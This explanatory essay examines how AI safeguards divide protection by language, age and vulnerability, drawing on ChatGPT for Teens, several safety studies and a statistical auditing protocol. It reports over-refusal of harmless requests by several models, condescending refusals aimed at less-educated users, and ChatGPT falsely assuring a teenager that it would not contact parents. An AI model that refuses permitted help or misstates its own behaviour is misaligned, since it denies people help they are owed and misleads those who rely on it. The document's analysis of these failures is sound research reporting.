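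Both sides should prefer a safeguard that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the variation between models suggests that safeguards can improve considerably. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models in 60 languages on translated harmful requests and on harmless requests with nearly the same wording. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B each gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the harmful requests, but Qwen3.5 refused 3.5% of the harmless ones while GPT-OSS refused 31.8%.

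They then trained smaller models on such pairs, teaching them to refuse one request and answer its near-twin. For Apertus, a Swiss open model, unsafe answers fell from 10.3% to 1.4% and refusals of harmless requests fell from 10.3% to 6.3%. Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included, which is encouraging for languages with little text. For Olmo, an American open model, unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The training also lowered Apertus's score on a test of school mathematics from 63.3% to 51.4%.

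## ChatGPT for Teens and protection by age

Few people object to protecting children more than adults. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot built on that principle for users aged 13 to 17.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the product as the same ChatGPT with extra protections and tools for schoolwork. The protections reduce exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings. A study mode guides teenagers through homework with hints and questions.

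According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents who link their account to a teenager's can block access at certain hours and turn off features such as voice and image generation, but cannot read conversations. If trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, OpenAI may alert the parent to the type of concern, without sharing a transcript. The teenager can end the link at any time, and OpenAI then tells the parent.

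OpenAI's chief executive had justified these trade-offs a year earlier in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers because the technology is new and powerful and minors need significant protection. For example, ChatGPT should help an adult, but not a teenager, write a short story that depicts a suicide. Altman accepted that these principles conflict and that not everyone would agree with the company's choice.

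### Guessing who is a teenager

OpenAI puts anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 directly into the teen version. It also estimates users' ages, because minors can claim to be adults. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, and how long their account has existed. Adults mistaken for minors can leave the teen version by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

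Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss 10 minors. A third of the restricted users would be adults, even though the system classifies 95% of adults correctly, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

The table compares this with two variations. In one, the developer is more cautious, so the system catches 98% of minors but flags 20% of adults. In the other, 60 of the minors give their real age, so the system, with its original error rates, has to find only the remaining 40.

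| Version of the example | Minors restricted | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of those restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| More cautious system | 98 | 2 | 180 | 65% |
| 60 minors give their real age | 96 | 4 | 45 | 32% |

The cautious system restricts 135 more adults to protect 8 more minors, or about 17 adults for each additional minor. OpenAI leans toward caution. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it defaults to the safer version when it is not confident about someone's age. In the last row, adults hold more than half of the accounts that the system itself moves (45 of 81), although the overall share hardly changes.

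The invented miss rate is realistic. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how many adults the system wrongly restricts. Most of them can correct the mistake with a selfie in a few minutes, but this is harder for someone who has no identity document or doesn't want to share her face. Minors who are mistaken for adults have little reason to report the error.

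Failing to identify a minor also becomes more dangerous if the developer relaxes the adult version. Suppose a single set of safeguards would leave 10 harmful answers in every 10,000 messages, and the developer replaces it with a teen version that leaves 4 and an adult version that leaves 20. Minors in the original example then face an average of 5.6, so they are safer as a group, but the 10 whom the system missed face twice the risk as before. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Its advisory council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the feature, and OpenAI delayed it in March.

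Some safeguards may not need an age limit. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said that humanlike language in chatbots was bad for children and probably for adults too. If he is right, OpenAI could remove it for everyone, which would also protect the minors whom age prediction misses.

### Common Sense Media's test

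On 7 October, Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, published a test of the new version run by its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after it. The testers posed as teenagers on accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical service.

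| Response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The most widely reported finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. It had missed almost as many before the launch, a difference of about six prompts. The number of replies that named a hotline fell more, by about 20, but the change varied by topic. The share fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The new safeguards may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. The Institute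 also didn't measure how consistently its testers scored the answers.

ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm, write plans for restricting food, or take part in sexual role-play, and the clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice sound. Its replies were about half as long as before, but on matched prompts their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade, about right for a 13-year-old, to nearly tenth grade. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that didn't call for any, which might teach teenagers to ignore them.

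To test the parental alerts, the Institute set up more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account. Testers then spent up to an hour talking openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI objected that a new link takes several hours to become active. The Institute found that some of the links had been less than three hours old. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told NPR that several others had been older and still produced no alerts.

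Those older links are good evidence that alerts are unreliable on new accounts. The Institute's explanation, that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, is less certain, because the accounts that produced alerts had also had much more time to become active. One of these, registered to a 13-year-old, produced only two alerts after the launch, although 251 of its prompts called for a crisis resource. A parent needs to hear about a crisis only once, so this is less bad than it sounds. Both alerts arrived within an hour of the testing on their subject, but neither gave the time of the conversation.

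Testers checked age prediction using accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, they discussed puberty, locker combinations and homework, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this but never switched the accounts to the teen version.

Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports OpenAI's response that its system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age. OpenAI says the extra protections are weaker until then. A week was therefore too short to show that the system would never have worked. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in trouble, and the delay is hard to reconcile with defaulting to the safer version when in doubt.

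OpenAI also told Fried that its own, larger data showed ChatGPT displaying more hotline resources to under-18s during the test period. That increase doesn't show how many warranted referrals ChatGPT missed. The two sides disagree about the purpose of the homework safeguard. A parent can set hours when new chats start in study mode, but testers left it by deleting a prefix from their message. OpenAI said this was deliberate because it had never meant the feature as a lock.

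The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work. The assessment discloses that some of the Institute's funding comes from makers of products it evaluates, though the Institute says they have no control over its results.

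### Whether teenagers got more protection

Neither side disputes that teenagers should get more protection than adults. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written before the institute tested the product, called separate, age-appropriate versions "the right direction". Whether that principle is right is a separate question from whether the product works, and each needs its own evidence.

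The test compared teenagers' accounts before and after the launch, and those accounts already had some extra protection beforehand, so it doesn't show whether teenagers are safer than adults on ChatGPT. Answering that would require running the same 201 prompts on a 30-year-old's account. If ChatGPT gave a crisis resource 60% of the time on that account, teenagers would be getting more help than adults, and at 85% they would be getting less.

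The Institute instead applied a protection floor. For the most severe harms, it expects ChatGPT to give a crisis resource in at least 95% of the cases that call for one. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT did so in 88% of these cases, both before and after the launch. A product can fail this standard and still protect teenagers better than it protects adults, so "unacceptable" and "more protective" could both be accurate.

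Keeping teenagers off ChatGPT goes much further than the evidence requires. It is like making a chatbot safe in Twi by refusing every message in Twi. A Miami mathematics teacher quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement says some students have nobody at home to help them when they get stuck. Those students would lose the most. Teenagers who lied about their age would stay on the adult version, where the Institute found no sign of teen protections. To prevent this, the Institute asks OpenAI to treat everyone not verified as an adult as underage. In the invented example, that would shut out all 900 adults until they proved their age.

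Its narrower recommendations are easier to defend. They include naming a hotline in every reply to a serious disclosure about suicide, eating disorders or psychosis, asking whether the teenager is safe, and matching the reading level to the user's age.

### Why age is easier to accept than other grounds

The teen version restricts people because of a characteristic they did not choose, which would be controversial for most other characteristics. Age differs from race or sex, as the philosopher Norman Daniels argued in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), because over a whole life each person receives both the treatment given to the young and the treatment given to the old. A 15-year-old who can't get help with her story about suicide will be able to get it at 18.

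The law also treats people differently by age. Countries set minimum ages for voting, drinking and signing contracts, and the EU's AI Act lists age among the vulnerabilities that AI systems must not exploit. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed under the age of 18. It accepted that some minors are more mature than some adults, but thought the law needed a line. A developer that draws the line at 18 is following a convention that already applies to most of its users.

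Neither of these reasons shows that teenagers are more vulnerable. To support that claim, OpenAI cites research on how they differ from adults in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) quotes the head of the American Psychological Association, who encourages developers to be more protective of younger users. Vulnerability also varies among teenagers. KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* describes earlier research by Common Sense Media, which found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. But the Institute detected no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

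Other grounds for unequal protection lack at least one of these advantages.

| Ground | Does everyone pass through it? | How the law usually treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Age under 18 | Yes | Allows both extra help and restrictions |
| Language | No | Sometimes requires services people can understand |
| Disability | No, though many people become disabled | Requires adjustments and bans much unequal treatment |
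| Poverty | No, though some people move in and out of it | Provides benefits, but rarely limits what poor adults may read or say |
| Nationality | No | Limits some rights, such as voting, and bans some unequal treatment |

Daniels's argument therefore doesn't apply to any of the other four. If a developer put every Burmese speaker on the teen settings, most of them would stay there for life. An adult with a learning disability could reasonably object to those settings because she would never outgrow them, even if she is easier to mislead than most adults. Disability law offers a better model, since it mainly requires help that a person can accept or refuse.

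But that argument is needed only to justify restrictions. Training a classifier on more Burmese text, or adding a helpline in Lebanon, takes nothing away from the people it protects, so it doesn't have to be justified by what they will be allowed to do later. Teenagers may also be at more risk than adults even when safeguards work equally well for both, whereas Burmese speakers are no worse at judging danger than English speakers and are at greater risk mostly because their safeguards are weaker and services are scarcer. That is a strong reason to improve their safeguards, but not to impose stricter rules on them.

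A developer that adjusted safeguards for poverty or nationality would have to guess them from conversations, and many users would find that more insulting than a wrong guess about their age. For most purposes, the developer doesn't need this information. A helpline has to match the country a user is in, whatever their nationality, and a poor adult with no doctor needs a useful answer more than a cautious one.

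### Teenagers outside the United States

OpenAI launched the teen version worldwide in stages. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gave 8 September as the expected date for full availability in Australia, three weeks after the general launch. Age prediction took much longer to reach Europe. In January 2026 OpenAI promised it to the EU in the coming weeks, but OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), published in May, still described it as coming soon. Until it arrived, a 14-year-old in Paris who registered as an adult was less likely to be moved to the teen version than one in Chicago. According to OpenAI's current help page, people in Italy are exempt from age prediction once they verify their age, which suggests that the system has since reached at least part of the EU.

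The rules for proving age also differ by country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document, so an adult mistaken for a teen may have to do more to leave the teen version. These differences come partly from local law, and a stricter check isn't necessarily worse.

It is harder to tell whether the safeguards work equally well across languages. All of the Institute's accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its results don't cover teenagers who write in Hausa. OpenAI has a partner that supplies local helplines, but this helps only where a helpline exists and ChatGPT mentions it. Alerts about self-harm depend on reviewers who can understand the conversation. Age prediction may also be less accurate where school hours, slang and teenagers' usual topics differ from those in its training data. OpenAI could check this by measuring and publishing, for each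 language, how often the teen version misses a crisis and how often age prediction is wrong.

### Privacy, autonomy and confidential help

To predict age, OpenAI analyses how everyone uses ChatGPT, including adults, and an adult who wants to avoid this has to give Persona a selfie or an identity document. Altman conceded that asking for identification compromises adults' privacy but thought it worthwhile. OpenAI adds that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. That is a reasonable answer for age checks, but OpenAI can also use teenagers' conversations to train its models by default, as it can with adults'. The company could change that default without weakening the teen version's safeguards, so putting safety ahead of privacy doesn't justify keeping it.

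The objection from autonomy is strongest for older teenagers. A 17-year-old may have good reasons to write fiction about suicide, perhaps because a friend has died, and in a matter of months she will be allowed to. OpenAI can reply that the restriction is temporary and that a mistake could be fatal. But under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, parents should guide children in line with their "evolving capacities", and a single set of rules for ages 13 to 17 fits that principle badly. Looser rules from 16 would fit better, but OpenAI would then have to distinguish 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. That is much harder than distinguishing children from adults, so it might have to rely on the ages teenagers give.

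Some teenagers need help without their parents knowing. One of the Institute's invented users, Amara, is 14, suicidal and living with an abusive father. During the test, she wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The Institute counted the missing alerts as failures for all its invented users, but an alert could have put Amara in more danger if her father had been the linked parent.

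To guard against this, OpenAI has a person review the case first, keeps quotes from the conversation out of the alert, and lets teenagers refuse to link accounts. But no alert goes out for a teenager without a linked parent. Teenagers with neglectful or dangerous parents are among the most vulnerable, and they are probably the least likely to have a useful link.

Adults have a better option because OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets them choose who should be told about a suicidal crisis. Teenagers can link only to a parent or guardian, and only to one at a time. Letting them also name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would reach some of those whom parental alerts fail or endanger, though OpenAI would need to check that this person was suitable.

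Teenagers also need to know what is confidential. In one test conversation on a linked 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT said it would not contact the user's parents, although parental alerts were on. A teenager who believes this may disclose more than she otherwise would, and may not ask for help again if she later finds out it was untrue.

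## Testing the same advice on users of different vulnerability

ChatGPT for Teens separates users by age, but the same answer can pose very different risks to two adults of the same age. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference for advice about health and money. They used about 2,700 Reddit posts to produce 48 questions that anyone might ask, such as how to lose weight without a gym. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions with no information about who was asking.

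The researchers also paid US professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each client's profile listed 14 facts, including income, health, religion and technical skill. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as heavy debt and a chronic illness.

OpenAI's model o3 then scored every answer twice from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a particular client. The scores were based on how likely and how severe any harm would be, and how well the answer guarded against it.

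| Subject and model | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

Scores for highly vulnerable clients fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with all three models. Scores for clients with low vulnerability were between 5 and 6.

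Each model treated clients equally by giving them all the same answer, but this left them with unequal risk. A developer that wants the remaining risk to be equal would have to give different people different answers, or find one answer that is equally safe for everyone. The scores don't measure how unequal the risk was, because nobody can convert a fall from 5 to 3 into a number of people harmed.

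One invented client, Aisha, is 17 and recovering from anorexia. The answer to the question about losing weight recommended eating fewer calories, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for most people, but following it could cause Aisha to relapse. The answer told people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional only in its last line.

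The researchers' other example is weaker. James, a delivery driver with two children, earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The answer suggested putting the money in a savings account while he decided. If his debt costs 20% a year and the account pays 4%, waiting costs him about $47 a month. The answer also listed paying off expensive debt, but after saving up to a year's expenses if his income was irregular. He would lose much more than $47 only if he followed the steps in that order.

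### How much of the gap came from the judge

When o3 scored an answer for a particular client, its instructions allowed it to add a point for low vulnerability and deduct one for high vulnerability. Scores for low-vulnerability clients rose by at most 0.74 points, so this rule could explain the entire increase. Scores for highly vulnerable clients fell by 1.76 to 2.18 points, and the rule could explain about half of that drop.

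The medium-vulnerability clients provide a cleaner test because the rule did not apply to them. Their scores fell by 0.54 to 0.97 points for health advice but by only 0.14 to 0.26 for financial advice. The basic finding is therefore better supported for health advice than for financial advice, and the two-point fall probably overstates the size of the effect.

The study has other limits. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. They asked the professionals to describe the risks each client would face from unsafe advice, so some of the danger was built into the profiles. Each theme had only three clients at each level of vulnerability, and people living in the United States wrote all the profiles. Companies have since replaced all three models.

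### When users say more about themselves

People often tell a chatbot something about their situation, which might make its advice safer. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts from a client's profile to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts using two rankings for each theme, one by ten professionals, who ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and one by 100 regular users of AI models, who ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

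With five facts added, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic score. The researchers describe the effect as minimal, but their finance results are better than that. The gap between the two scores in finance fell from 1.74–1.88 points without added facts to 0.71–0.89 with the five most relevant ones. In health, it fell from 2.22 to 1.44 for Claude and from 2.14 to 1.32 for Gemini.

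The scoring rule let o3 deduct one point for high vulnerability. The gap that remained in finance is smaller than that, so it is poor evidence that people who disclose their finances still get unsafe advice. The gap in health is too large for the rule to explain all of it.

Users generally planned to mention the right facts. On average, the two rankings shared 4.5 of their top five facts in health and 3.75 in finance, and the researchers' choice of ranking made no significant difference. But a user who mentions five facts still leaves out nine others that the judge could see, and a model may not use the facts it is given.

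Average rankings also hide individual cases. For questions about diet, professionals put health first and users put age first. If Aisha followed the users' ranking and mentioned only one fact, she would say that she is 17, not that she has had anorexia. Someone ashamed of his drinking may disclose less than survey participants say they would. Even the professionals disagreed about which facts matter for advice on substance use, with agreement of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 for debt.

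### Real conversations in four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scale to real users' conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full conversation histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A different AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each health conversation without seeing the user's other chats. It gave between 21% and 26% of them a score of 3 or lower, depending on the country.

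In 5,657 conversations, the user's earlier chats had revealed lasting facts about their health or circumstances. When the judge saw these facts, the share of conversations scoring 3 or lower rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. Based on the researchers' percentages, roughly 1,030 conversations that had seemed safe were now rated risky, and about 150 moved the other way. Scores fell most for fitness advice. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy strength exercises that could have caused a hernia in a user who had had surgery on the small intestine.

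This judge could also adjust its overall score by a point for vulnerability, but that rule did not apply to its separate ratings of likelihood, severity and safeguards. All three ratings moved towards greater risk in every country, so the rule is unlikely to be the main cause of the shift. Having to look for vulnerabilities might still lead a judge to rate everything more pessimistically.

The researchers could not see whether anyone came to harm, and their paid volunteers do not represent the four populations. One researcher read 128 of the conversations the judge had rated risky and found a specific fault in each, but nobody similarly checked for risky answers the judge had missed.

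Their results suggest that disclosure often fails because the model does not act on it. In the risky cases they examined, the user had usually already mentioned the relevant condition, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the user but did not add a warning or suggest seeing a doctor. Newer versions did not reliably do better. The share of risky conversations rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2, most clearly in India and Nigeria.

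Chatbots may also give vulnerable people worse answers. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) compared simulated users with and without mental health vulnerabilities, and found significantly more concerning chatbot behaviour towards the vulnerable ones.

### The case against tailoring

If an answer is riskier for some people, one remedy is to give them a different one. *PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes safeguards that depend on a user's profession, health and tolerance for risk. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines user-specific safety as a model's ability to recognise when an answer that is safe for most people would endanger a particular group, and to refuse to give it. Refusing is a poor standard for Aisha, who needs a different answer about food and weight more than she needs no answer. The definition also requires the model to know which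 group the user belongs to.

To know how vulnerable a user is, a company has to collect and keep sensitive information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella favour using it for safety but warn that it could also enable surveillance. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. Some of the most contentious information may be unnecessary, since neither ethnicity nor religion reached the top five for any theme in the rankings that Kempermann and colleagues collected. Health and income often did, however, and many people would be just as reluctant to share those.

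*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how stored personal details can also make a model less careful, leading it to treat a harmful request as legitimate.

Another danger is that the model stereotypes the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused more questions from people described as foreign and less educated. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 also gave fewer correct answers to questions about common misconceptions when the description mentioned little education or poor English. The researchers read through the refusals and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone, so knowing who the user is does not inevitably lead to condescension.

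Those tests date from 2024, but later studies found similar problems. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), Claude Sonnet models often gave wrong answers to people described as having basic reading skills, or steered them to simpler material. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models harmless tasks with and without a short description of the user. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks with no description and 38.1% with one that mentioned only a job and hobbies. Adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that description raised refusals to 46.0%. More than half of the increase came from adding a description that didn't mention the condition, and the effect of mentioning it was not statistically reliable for every model. Still, users who mention a condition to get better help could be refused more often.

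Results vary with the task and with how the model learns about the user. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more often when users stated that they were Black. But *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals when people of different identities asked GPT-4 and a Llama model for career advice, although the tone of the answers varied. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that differences in how models responded to Black and White users could reverse, depending on whether the model learned the user's race from an explicit statement or from earlier conversations. A test that uses only one kind of description is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats a group in general.

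Some people get worse answers even when the model has no profile of them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models the same writing requests in English of varying fluency. The models tended to answer poorly organised requests with poorly organised text, though they did not copy spelling mistakes. Answer quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5 for each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, rated from 1 to 4. The effect is small, but a ban on profiling would not remove it.

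### Asking, changing the default or adapting

A developer could have the model ask a question before giving advice, make the default answer safer for everyone, or have the model adapt its answer to the information it has about the user.

Suppose 100,000 people ask how to lose weight, and 2,000 of them have had an eating disorder. The usual answer seriously harms 2% of those 2,000, or 40 people, and 10 of the other 98,000. An answer written for people with a history of eating disorders would harm 0.2% of the 2,000, or 4 people. A safer default answer, which opens with a warning and leaves out the weighing and measuring, would harm 0.8%, or 16 people. If the model asks users whether they have had an eating disorder, half of the 2,000 say yes. If it searches their past conversations, it recognises 60% of the 2,000 but wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000.

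| Response | People harmed among the 2,000 | Cost to the other 98,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 40 | None |
| Ask first | 22 | A personal question |
| Safer default | 16 | Less detail |
| Adapt from past conversations | 18 | 4,900 people get an answer meant for someone else, and the system searches everyone's history |
| Safer default and a question | 10 | Less detail and a personal question |

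The ranking depends on the figures. Asking would do better than the safer default if more than two-thirds of the 2,000 answered truthfully, and adapting would do better if the system recognised more than two-thirds of them. The safer default works without disclosure or recognition, so it is the best choice when people are likely to hide the relevant fact. The combination in the last row is a large improvement, but it still leaves people who have had an eating disorder about 50 times as likely to be harmed as the others, so a developer that insisted on equal residual risk would have to count it as a failure.

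There is some evidence that asking users about their circumstances makes answers safer. Wu, Sun and colleagues found in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* that giving models details about the user raised average safety scores from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Their method for choosing what to ask improved scores by up to 31.6% with an average of 2.7 questions. However, the scores also measured empathy and fit with the user's circumstances, so not all of the improvement was in safety. Child safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) criticised chatbots for giving advice before they understood a young person's situation.

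Questions let users see what information they are being asked for and choose not to give it. But they are a bad way to begin in an emergency. Someone who describes chest pain during exercise needs to hear that it may be urgent before she answers questions about her medical history.

Some safer defaults have almost no downside. The answer to Aisha's question already contained the right warning, and moving it to the top would not make the answer less useful to other readers. James's answer could have put paying off expensive debt ahead of a year's savings. These changes protect people who disclose nothing about themselves, without singling anyone out.

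But no default can cover every condition. A fitness plan that warned about every kind of surgery would be so long that few people would read the warnings. A developer might instead make the model refuse more often, but that has its own drawbacks. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examined refusals in mental health conversations through a survey of 53 people and interviews with 16. It describes a refusal as an experience that begins with what the person expected from the chatbot and continues into what they do afterwards. A default that is too strict can therefore affect whether someone keeps looking for help.

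Adapting advice to a user is most useful when they have already mentioned a fact that changes it. One Brazilian user asked ChatGPT about building a relationship with a relative, and it encouraged them to lower their boundaries. The user had said in earlier conversations that this relative abused them in childhood. A chatbot couldn't sensibly assume such a history by default, and it could hardly ask everyone about it.

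A developer can adapt to facts like these without guessing from a user's education, nationality or English. Surgery on the small intestine changes which exercises are safe, but being foreign doesn't change the correct answer to an anatomy question. A sensible policy would be to start with the safest default that is still useful, ask for missing facts when the advice depends on them, and adapt to what users have chosen to share. Adapted advice should include the fact it is based on, so that the user can correct that fact if it is wrong or out of date.

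## How a developer could justify and audit its allocation

A developer that has decided how to divide protection still has to check that each group gets what the company intended, and to give reasons to the people who get less. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) proposes a protocol for the checking, which compares how well automated safety systems serve speakers of different languages and dialects.

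All three have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, which builds systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. They tested none of its products. Tuteliq would benefit if buyers believed the paper's broader claim that software should classify a message by what it does and not by its words. But the paper doesn't test that claim, and the protocol doesn't depend on it.

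### The protocol

The protocol has eight steps, starting with test messages that native speakers have written or checked. Machine translation is cheaper but can badly distort a test. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, describe a project that found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations before a more careful process cut the figure to 12%. Translated tests also tend to use formal language, and models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and Javanese. Tests written by native speakers can still be skewed toward one country. An Arabic test drew on 110 speakers from eight countries, but about two-thirds of them came from Egypt.

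Next, the developer pairs each harmful message with a harmless one worded as similarly as possible. A message asking a 13-year-old to keep a chat secret from her mother is alarming if it comes from an adult stranger, but not if it comes from an older brother planning a surprise present. A system that reacts only to the words will treat the two alike. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language.

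For every language, the developer then reports the share of harmless messages that the system flags and the share of harmful messages that it misses. The headline result for each error rate is the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages. The developer also tests harmful messages with no telltale words and messages that mix languages or scripts, says who labelled the messages, keeps the test out of training data, and keeps it up to date.

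Few existing tests do all this. Of the 27 safety tests that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only five systematically measured over-restriction, and 18 made no allowance for dialects or mixed languages. These counts involve some judgement, since a second scorer gave identical ratings only about half the time. In one of the five tests that measured over-restriction, filters designed to catch unusual text blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries. Those filters could have scored well on a test that counted only the harm they missed.

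A chatbot developer would also need a measure of lost usefulness, such as the safety cost.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a system makes mistakes in exactly 10% of cases in every language, and a developer tests it on 100 cases in each. Chance alone could produce 7 mistakes in one language and 13 in another. The typical deviation, or standard error, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), which is 3 percentage points. With ten languages, the highest and lowest results will on average be about 3.08 standard errors apart, so the developer should expect a gap of about 9.2 points even though the system's true error rate is the same in every language.

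Sabadin and colleagues got the same figure by simulation. This table gives some of their other results, all for a true error rate of 10% in every language.

| Cases per language | Expected gap, 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The expected gap widens with each added language, so a company that tests more languages can look less fair than one that tests only two. Halving the gap takes four times as many cases.

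Ratios are even more misleading when a safeguard rarely fails. If the true failure rate is 1% in all ten languages and the developer runs 400 cases in each, the worst language will have about seven failures on average and the best about one. Someone who compared only those two would conclude that speakers of one faced several times the danger that speakers of the other did.

Researchers often use a bootstrap to show how uncertain a result is, but it works badly for the gap between the best and worst languages. A computer draws new samples from the test results, with repeats, recalculates the gap each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of those gaps. The highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, and the resampled gaps are almost always above zero, so the interval excludes zero even when all the languages are equal. In the simulations, the interval never included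 zero when the true gap was zero. The original results also tend to exaggerate the gap, and resampling adds more noise. When the true gap was 10 points, the 95% interval contained it only 64–76% of the time.

A permutation test instead estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce. The computer pools the results from all languages and reassigns them at random, keeping the number of cases in each language the same. Any gap in the shuffled data must be due to chance. After thousands of shuffles, the developer knows the average chance gap and how often chance produces one as large as the gap it observed. With ten languages, 100 cases each and a 10% error rate, a 12-point gap is weak evidence of unequal service, because it is only 2.8 points above the average chance gap and chance would produce a gap of 12 points or more over 10% of the time.

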